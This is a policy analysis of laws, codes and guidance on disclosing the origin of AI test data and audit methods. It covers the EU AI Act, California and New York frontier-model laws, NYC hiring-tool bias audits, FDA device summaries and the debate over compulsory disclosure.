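The benefits auditor chose to report where its questions came from. Most laws on advanced AI put duties on the companies that develop models, and few specify what outside auditors must disclose. These laws still affect the official in charge of the benefits chatbot, because companies often build chatbots on another company's general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. If only the developer knows what went into a model's tests, the people who build on that model can't interpret its score.

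### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit duty. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, which include, where applicable, information on the data used for "training, testing and validation", including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". Companies must also state the number of data points and explain how they obtained and selected the data. Complete documentation would cover much of what the benefits auditor recorded about sourcing, selection and removal, but not who wrote the reference answers.

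The Act is less clear about which tests count. It defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before release. This seems to cover a benchmark that a developer runs before launch, but not a test that an outsider runs a year later. But the definition refers to AI systems, while Annex XI refers to models, so a company could dispute how far the definition applies. A company could also describe all its data in one passage, with only one sentence about the test items.

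The public sees none of this documentation. Companies must give it to the AI Office (the EU body that supervises general-purpose models) and to national authorities on request, and those bodies must keep it confidential. Article 53 also requires a public summary, but it covers only training content.

Companies that build products on a model get a shorter version. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles them to information on the type and provenance of testing data and how the model's provider curated it, subject to trade-secret protection. If the benefits chatbot operated in the EU, the company that built it could learn something about the tests of the underlying model. The official would have to ask that company, which would have no duty under these provisions to share the information.

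Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. That list does not include test items, so the general duty on testing data still covers their origin.

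According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, includes a standard form on which a company might write little about its data. Dastra, a compliance-software company, reproduces the form's fields. They cover training, testing and validation data together. The company selects the types of data and their provenance from lists, then describes how it obtained and selected the data. Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*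 notes that the final code gave more detail on this description than earlier drafts, and recommends machine-readable answers so that regulators can compare them. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, explains that the form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, and that providers keep the documentation for 10 years.

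An answer like "publicly available datasets" would describe both a benchmark written by a legal clinic and one copied from an internet forum. Useful detail fits better in the written description, and a regulator who wants it may have to ask for more than the form contains.

### The EU code's safety chapter

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying with the Act. The code has no fines of its own, but the Act's fines apply whether or not a company signs.

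The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires these reports to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The company must also describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored the evaluations, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. Requiring all relevant results should make cherry-picking harder, because leaving out a bad one would break the commitment. However, the company still decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office would need run logs to notice a missing one.

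The report must also contain "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". The stated purpose is to help others interpret the results independently. The company must provide any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

Five samples are enough to show what a typical item looks like. The AI Office could see whether the questions resemble exam papers or messages from real users, for example. But five are too few to show the mix of sources. If the benefits auditor's 1,000 questions were one evaluation under the code, the chance that five random ones would include none of the 200 from the logs is:

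0.8^5 ≈ 33%

The AI Office would need 14 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the logs. It can ask for more, since the code obliges companies to supply "a sufficiently large number" of random samples on request. Even a large sample wouldn't show who wrote the questions, when they wrote them, or what the company removed beforehand. The company also draws the sample itself, and the reporting requirement includes no way to check that the sample is random.

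Appendix 3 of the code sets standards for the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science summarises it as requiring evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is correct for the conditions of the test and is not caused by a flaw in the method. The code's examples of how to show this include keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings. Its examples for external validity include documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

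Appendix 3 also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that elicitation methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the company expects people to use it. A company could therefore report accurate scores and still fail the standard because it chose its tests badly. But the appendix asks companies to test well, and they could do that without giving the AI Office a full account of where each test item came from.

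The code addresses one route to contamination by barring signatories from training on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' post-release tests without the evaluators' express permission. This rule would help outside auditors a good deal, though without a secure enclave they would have to trust the company to follow it. Signatories also can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

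Signatories send the full report to the AI Office, not the public. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail even to the AI Office.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and its definition of training "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer". On a plain reading, the requirement therefore covers a developer's test data. The law applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 and available to Californians. Developers had to post documentation on their websites by January 1, 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification.

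The law requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used in development. Developers have to state:

- the sources or owners of the datasets and how they serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, which can be in general ranges
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
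- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

For a benchmark, those answers would give the public more information than any other US law on general-purpose models requires. They would cover the benchmark's source, age and processing, and perhaps whether a language model wrote it, but not the number of rejected items or the results of any contamination check.

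The summary covers datasets used "in the development" of a system, so a developer could argue for a narrower reading that excludes benchmarks run on the finished model. This argument is weaker if the developer used the scores to choose between versions. The definition also refers to testing by the developer, so it wouldn't cover the benefits auditor's questions, though it could cover tests the chatbot's developer ran before launch.

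Companies have so far read the law as requiring little detail. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short statements that list broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from business partners and data from users, but not individual datasets. A category that broad could include a benchmark without readers learning that the developer used it as a test. The official in charge of the benefits chatbot could not tell from such a statement whether the legal clinic's 400 questions had been in the underlying model's training data.

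xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025 to stop the state's training data disclosure law. It argued that the law takes its property unconstitutionally by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, compels speech, and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction that would have blocked the law while the case continued, but did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. The case concerns the training data that makes a model valuable. A developer would probably find it harder to claim that the origin of a public benchmark is a trade secret.

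AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. It would probably be enforced through California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That amount is trivial for a large developer unless a court counts violations by user or by day.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

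None of this requires a developer to explain where its test items came from. A developer could report that its model failed to help with a dangerous biology task without saying who wrote the task. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might apply to a developer that reported a reassuring score and hid the fact that the test was contaminated or hand-picked, but it would be much harder to apply to one that said very little. Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they have to describe the nature of the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

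New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep records of their tests with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Replicating a test usually requires the test items or a precise account of how to produce them, so this version came closer to requiring a provenance record than SB 53 does. Later amendments brought the Act largely into line with California's approach, which relies on published frameworks and summaries. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

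Three states went further in 2026 by passing laws on outside audits, which Transparency Coalition describes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group campaigns for such laws and advised or testified on some of these three states' laws.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access, record retention and the publication of results. An auditor with access to records could ask where a developer's test items came from, but readers of the published results will learn the answer only if the auditor includes it.

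California passed two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

The California working groups probably offer the best current chance of a provenance requirement in US law. They could add one to an audit standard without new legislation, before auditors settle into other habits. If they limit the standards to qualifications and conflicts of interest, a registered auditor could still publish an 85% score without disclosing where the questions came from.

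### Federal reviews and the White House accord

The US government tests some frontier models before release but has not told the public how. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 to set up a framework for this testing. Newsday (2026) reported that the government may examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, and that developers can choose whether to take part. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited an official who said the framework was finished by its August 1 deadline, and reported that it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

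*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House briefed companies on August 4 and had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Only companies that may take part would know the details. The secrecy matters because even a voluntary review can have serious consequences. In June, the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market through export controls, before working with the company to strengthen their security.

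In a September 9 letter, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

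The same distinction applies to test data. The government could keep the test questions private but disclose that its specialists wrote 300 in May about attacks on power grids, and that no developer had seen them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model that passed the review was tested on new questions or old public benchmarks.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

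Under the two-page accord, the outside auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). An auditor could do this by confirming that a company ran its planned tests and acted on the results, without examining what the tests contained. If the tests were contaminated, the controls might appear to work even if they didn't. The four layers do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or describe the test data.

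The accord also leaves the choice of auditor open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticises the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense.

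### Voluntary guidance for evaluators

Technical guidance covers test data in more detail than most of these laws, but it is voluntary. NIST released an initial draft of its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST had probably not finalized the guide by July, because the international network, which builds on NIST's work, still linked to the draft in its own guide published that month.

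The NIST draft divides its practices into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is written mainly for technical staff, but NIST also invited comments from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists. These users are the most likely to ask where the questions came from. The draft advises sharing details of an evaluation and its data, but an evaluator could do this by releasing the questions and settings without explaining who wrote the questions or how many others they rejected.

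The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, asks evaluators in its guide to investigate where existing benchmarks came from. Before choosing a benchmark, they should document what it is said to measure and whether that is accurate, using available information on how it was built, validated and previously used. They should also inspect test items by hand where possible and consider the risk of contamination.

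Evaluators should also record how they divided the items and why. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using two to five items for early experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up and 20–30% for the final score. Under this split, at most about 300 of the benefits auditor's 1,000 questions would count towards the published result if it had used the rest to adjust its instructions. The guide adds that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. It also recommends recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded.

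This is good advice, but it has two limits for provenance. Most of it concerns what evaluators should document or retain, and private records don't help the reader of an audit report. The guide also explicitly excludes building new evaluations, so it covers the 400 questions the benefits auditor took from the public benchmark but not the 600 the auditor generated or collected. It describes preregistration as best practice, though, which would help with those 600 as well.

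OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations focuses more on what to tell readers, but its list of disclosures has no separate entry for where the tasks came from.

### What each instrument requires

Only the EU's documentation duties and AB 2013 clearly require developers to describe the origin of data used in testing, and both have a serious weakness. EU regulators can demand a detailed account but must keep it confidential. The EU code adds real examples of test items, which also go to the regulator. AB 2013 requires a public account but allows a summary so general that it may not identify a single benchmark. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the White House accord instead cover risk assessments, their results or the company's controls.

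These rules would be of little direct use to the benefits official because they concern the underlying model, while the chatbot's 85% depends on the auditor's own questions. The EU's separate rules on test data for high-risk uses of AI apply to particular systems rather than to general-purpose models.

| Instrument | What it requires on test inputs | Who receives it | Start and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
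| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Type, provenance and curation of testing data; Annex XI adds quantity and selection | AI Office and national authorities on request; a shorter version for companies building on the model | August 2025; since August 2026, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Description of tests and tasks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation | AI Office | Before a model goes on the market; signing is voluntary, but the Act's fines apply |
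| California AB 2013 | General summary of data sources, dates, processing and synthetic data, with testing included in the definition of training | The public | January 2026; no penalty of its own |
| California SB 53 | No specific duty; summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public | January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No specific duty; similar to SB 53 | The public and the state | January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
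| Illinois SB 315 | Left largely to the annual independent audit | Auditors, with publication rules for the results | Enacted in 2026; audits are compulsory |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on standards that working groups have yet to set | Depends on the same standards | Enacted in 2026; unregistered auditors may not offer audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | None; a study of licensing for auditors | State legislators | Enacted in 2026; possible bill in 2027 |
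| June 2026 executive order | Unpublished | The federal government and participating companies | Framework due by August 2026; voluntary |
| White House accord | None; an outside check on companies' controls | A committee of each company's board | September 2026; no legal penalty |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Details of the evaluation and its data | Readers of evaluation reports | January 2026; voluntary |
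| International network's guide | Construction of existing benchmarks, division of items and full logs | Mainly the evaluator's own records | July 2026; voluntary |
| OpenAI's guidance | Contamination checks and a description of the tasks | Readers of evaluation reports | May 2026; voluntary |

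## Disclosure rules for hiring tools, medical devices and other regulated uses

Rules for particular uses of AI come closer to what the benefits official needs, because they apply to a finished tool and sometimes to its audit. The closest is New York City's Local Law 144, which has required employers since July 2023 to disclose the source of the data used in audits of their hiring software. Researchers have collected what employers published.

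### New York City's rules on audit data

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Employers must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor works out each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. Then:

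impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest group's scoring rate

If 55% of men and 44% of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) normally requires auditors to use historical data, which comes from real use of the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, they can use test data, which means any other data. The summary on the employer's website must include "the source and explanation of the data". If the auditor used test data, the summary must also explain why and describe how the data "was generated and obtained".

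Under a similar rule, the benefits auditor would have had to justify taking 800 of its 1,000 questions from other sources when it had 9,400 real ones from June alone. New York's rules require less disclosure about filtering. Summaries must give the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and details of any group that the auditor left out because it made up less than 2% of the data. Summaries don't have to mention other records that the auditor or the company removed.

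### An audit of random numbers

One of the clearest data statements comes from Landed, a hiring-software company. Landed (2025) explained that it does not record applicants' sex or race, so its auditor, Conductor AI, invented 35,000 applicants, with 5,000 in each of seven racial and ethnic groups, half men and half women. According to the statement, the auditor then gave each applicant a random score from 0 to 100 "using python's random.uniform function".

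The scores therefore came from a standard programming function, not from Landed's software, and the table would look the same even if the software rejected every Black applicant. The function gave every invented applicant the same chance of a high score, so all the groups were bound to do about equally well. The published impact ratios run from 0.95 to 1.00. A ratio below 0.8 for one of the smallest groups, with 2,500 invented applicants, would have required a scoring rate below about 41%, roughly nine standard errors under the expected 50%.

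The statement seems to satisfy the disclosure requirement, since it explains why the auditor used test data and how the auditor made it. Random numbers also fit the city's definition of test data. A careful reader can tell from the statement that the results are worthless as evidence about bias, which the ratios alone would not show. But a job applicant who doesn't know what the function does might see a table of ratios close to 1 and feel reassured. Landed (2024) had described the same method a year earlier, so the company was still using it after a year of public disclosure.

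### Language models as job candidates

*Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), by the auditing firm BABL AI, is harder to interpret. It covers an AI interviewer made by the hiring-software company Eightfold AI. The interviewer asks candidates questions aloud, transcribes their answers and has a language model score the transcript. To test for bias by sex, Eightfold used real interviews from 2025. It had too little data on race, so it had a language model play job candidates with 12 personas, such as "anxious" and "evasive". A language model also generated names for each racial group.

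Readers learn from this that Eightfold ran the tests itself, that the interviews in the race comparison were synthetic, and that a name was the only sign of a candidate's race. The test therefore could not have detected, for example, bias caused by speech recognition errors with some accents. BABL AI drew attention to the synthetic data in its opening letter and warned that real interviews might differ.

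The impact ratios by race were all above 0.96, and BABL AI passed the tool. The summary does not identify the model that played the candidates or include its instructions or the list of names. It also leaves unclear whether the model that scored the transcripts had access to the names. If it didn't, similar scores for every group would be expected.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* covers an older audit of software that analyses webcam images of candidates during online tests. According to the summary, the system's real data lacked self-declared demographic labels, so HackerRank, the software's maker, used publicly available data instead. BABL AI acknowledged that this data was limited in amount and quality, but as with Eightfold, the limitations did not change its audit opinion.

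### What the published audits disclosed

Most auditors used historical data, so these examples are not typical. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, about four reports, the researchers could not tell which kind the auditor had used, even though employers have to publish an explanation of the data.

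Employers did worse on some other details. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the city also requires. In 62%, they could not identify the job the tool was for, though the city does not require that detail.

Even when an audit discloses that it used historical data, readers may not know whose data it was. The investment firm Franklin Templeton posted Conductor AI's *AEDT Bias Audit* (2024) for a tool called Fit Score, which used 2023 data from multiple employers across the United States. New York City allows an employer to rely on pooled data if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, with no explanation.

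Pooling matters because employers use the same tool differently. A tool might treat men and women equally around the median score but favour men among the top 10%. An employer that interviews only the top 10% would then discriminate against women, and a pooled audit based on the median would not reveal this. The benefits official would face a similar problem if the developer reported a single score for questions pooled from 20 agencies' chatbots.

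Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. Suppose that a tool gave a favourable result to s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and that x other applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its true rate would lie between:

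s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the audit of Eightfold's interviewer, 395 candidates were women, about 295 of them scored at or above the median, and 1,235 candidates had no recorded sex. The formula gives women a scoring rate between 18% and 94%. If the men's rate stays the same, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.24 or as high as 1.24, compared with the published 0.99. Both extremes are very unlikely, since the missing candidates were surely not all women with the same result. But the comparison leaves out 43% of the candidates, and a reader could not tell that from the 0.99 alone.

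In the audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption, and 28% could have been if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors explain in detail how they collected, combined and filtered their data, perhaps in a datasheet.

### Employers that published nothing

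The published audits don't show how many employers should have posted one. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Null Compliance* by having 155 students act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

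Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so 95% of these employers did not necessarily break it. Under the city's definition, the law covers employers only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two interviews 30% each. The law covers that employer, but not one that uses the same software, gives the score and one interview 40% each, and never lets the score overrule anything else. Outsiders can't see how each company uses the score, so they can't tell which one the law covers.

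When an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it chose not to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said it complied by using such tools only for jobs outside New York City.

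The same discretion makes it hard to generalise from the published results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a related study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the penalty for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day. The published audits may therefore be skewed towards favourable results.

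Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two findings differ less than they appear to, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also drew their sample mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

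The city has done little to check the audits that employers did post. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department.

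These counts don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company may have had several problems and nobody has fully investigated them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts such audits. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

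The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce a rule about data sources, because a rejected applicant may suspect discrimination but is very unlikely to complain that an employer's audit used random numbers.

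### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed data rules for "high-risk" systems than New York has for hiring tools, but hardly any of the information it requires will be public. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules might not count as high-risk, but one that assesses claims probably would.

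Article 10 of the Act sets standards for training, validation and testing data. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must manage where its data comes from and how it collects, labels and cleans that data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. If a system does not involve training a model, these requirements apply only to its testing data.

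Annex IV lists what the provider must write down, and here the Act treats test data more lightly.

| Subject | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Managing origin, collection and preparation (Article 10) | Required | Required |
| Relevance, representativeness and errors (Article 10) | Required | Required |
| Description in the technical documentation (Annex IV) | Provenance, scope and main characteristics; how the provider obtained and selected the data; labelling and cleaning | "Information about" the data and its main characteristics |
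| Records of testing (Annex IV) | Not applicable | Test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |

A provider therefore has to know where its test data came from, but could argue that the technical documentation need not describe the origin in detail. This gap is odd because the Act explicitly requires the documentation for general-purpose models to include the provenance of testing data. A regulator could, however, reasonably treat origin as one of the data's main characteristics. Test logs also help guard against cherry-picking if they include abandoned runs.

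Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish documentation about a dataset from access to the data. They find that current transparency rules on personal information, including those in the AI Act, require only documentation. This leaves outsiders with little to check, since they can't establish how a developer collected its data just by querying the finished model. The Act does let regulators see the datasets themselves in some circumstances. An agency that buys a high-risk system should receive instructions with relevant information on the test data "when appropriate", which gives the provider much discretion. The public has no right to the technical documentation.

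None of this has produced a compliance record yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Delays to technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so a standard on datasets could settle how much providers must record about test items. The European standards bodies were still drafting one at the end of 2025. International standards offer some help in the meantime. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Both are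 voluntary, and certifying a management system does not show that any particular test used good questions.

### AI in US federal agencies

The benefits chatbot belongs to a state agency, but if a federal agency ran it, rules from the White House budget office might apply. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, explain that federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it. They must also write an impact assessment that covers the quality and appropriateness of the data, and have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps.

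An official under these rules would have good grounds to reject a test with only 200 real questions out of 1,000, even without a duty to publish the questions' sources. The official would also need permission to run a better test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that almost bought an AI product under a licence that banned any "test or review". Federal agencies must ensure that their contracts do not prevent them from testing public-facing or high-stakes AI.

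### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices give regulators much more information about test data than they give the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before sale and publishes a summary for many of them. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies describe how they collected their test data, which patients and clinical sites it came from, and how they established the right answers. It also recommended that test data be independent of training data, for instance by coming from different hospitals. These recommendations cover what companies send to the FDA, so following them does not by itself inform doctors or patients.

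*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined public summaries for 1,012 devices and scored them on 17 points. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries did not report any measure of performance, so they gave readers neither a test result nor a description of the patients it came from. The average rose by less than one point after the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published principles for good practice in 2021. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries show, because companies may have submitted details that were left out of them. But a hospital choosing between two devices usually has only the public summaries.

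### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies pay for the audits and must publish the reports, though they can remove confidential information. The audits cover a company's legal duties, including how it assesses the risks of its recommendation algorithms, so they are much broader than a test of one AI system.

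The European Commission's rules for these audits require auditors who check only some of a company's records to explain how they chose the sample size and the selection method. New York has no equivalent requirement for hiring audits. A rule like the Commission's would have required the benefits chatbot's auditor to explain why it drew 260 of the 9,400 log questions and how it selected them. It might not have covered the 400 questions that a language model wrote, because those were not sampled from existing records.

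## Whether disclosure should be compulsory, and to whom

A legal duty to disclose could require auditors to describe how they produced their test items or to publish the items themselves. In the benefits audit, the description fits on one page and states, for instance, that 200 questions came from June's logs. The items are 1,000 questions with reference answers, including some from people explaining why they can't afford food. Several objections to a duty are strong against publishing the items but much weaker against describing how they were produced.

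### The case for a public duty

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, recommend a law requiring disclosure of the key results and methods of AI audits. They interviewed leading practitioners and surveyed 152 people who conduct audits or do related work, such as research or advocacy. In the survey, 82% thought disclosure should be compulsory, but 42% wanted the full code, methods and outcomes disclosed, while 39% wanted only key metrics. A rule limited to key metrics could still allow an auditor to report a score of 85% without disclosing where the evaluation data came from.

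In practice, however, only 7 of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process supplied any documentation, and 4 supplied results. Several said client agreements prevented them from sharing more. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said she can't demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". An auditor who insists on publishing loses work to one who doesn't, so auditors may all keep their methods secret even if most would prefer to publish. Requiring every auditor to disclose would solve this, because clients could no longer find one who offers complete secrecy. This is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory instead of relying on voluntary cards, and it applies to test items as much as to results.

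The 82% figure is weaker evidence. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, most were from the US, and just 12 had audited systems for their own employer. The result therefore mostly leaves out the views of the companies that would have to disclose more.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also suggest that openness can improve audits. One journalist they interviewed gives the company under investigation all the methods, data and code, because it has a strong incentive to find mistakes. The individual auditors whom several respondents named as the best had all published at least one audit, though this may only be because auditors who publish are better known.

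*Audit Cards* supports standard reporting but leaves open who should receive the cards. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies it examined, only 8 call for information on the integrity of an evaluation and only 2 on the evaluators' access and resources. It acknowledges that readers can't easily verify what an auditor discloses, but argues that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that explicit disclosure is a first step towards both. That seems right for test items, since nobody can prove that an auditor lied about the source of its questions if it never stated one.

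The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026 is about evaluators who work inside frontier AI companies. Its signatories want the companies to allow the public release of "findings and evidence". Companies could ask for redactions only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. A company that wanted to withhold something would therefore have to justify it. But "intellectual property" is a broad exception, and a company could argue that it covers both test items and accounts of their origin. The letter also doesn't specify whether "evidence" includes either of these.

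### The case for tiers

Tiered disclosure means giving the public, auditors and regulators different levels of detail. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends it in the post it wrote for the AAIMES Network, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as "a case for maximum transparency". Openness is the default, and the post lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

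- test data with dangerous contents, such as instructions for making weapons
- findings from adversarial tests that would help people get around a model's safeguards
- test items that could end up in the training data of later models.

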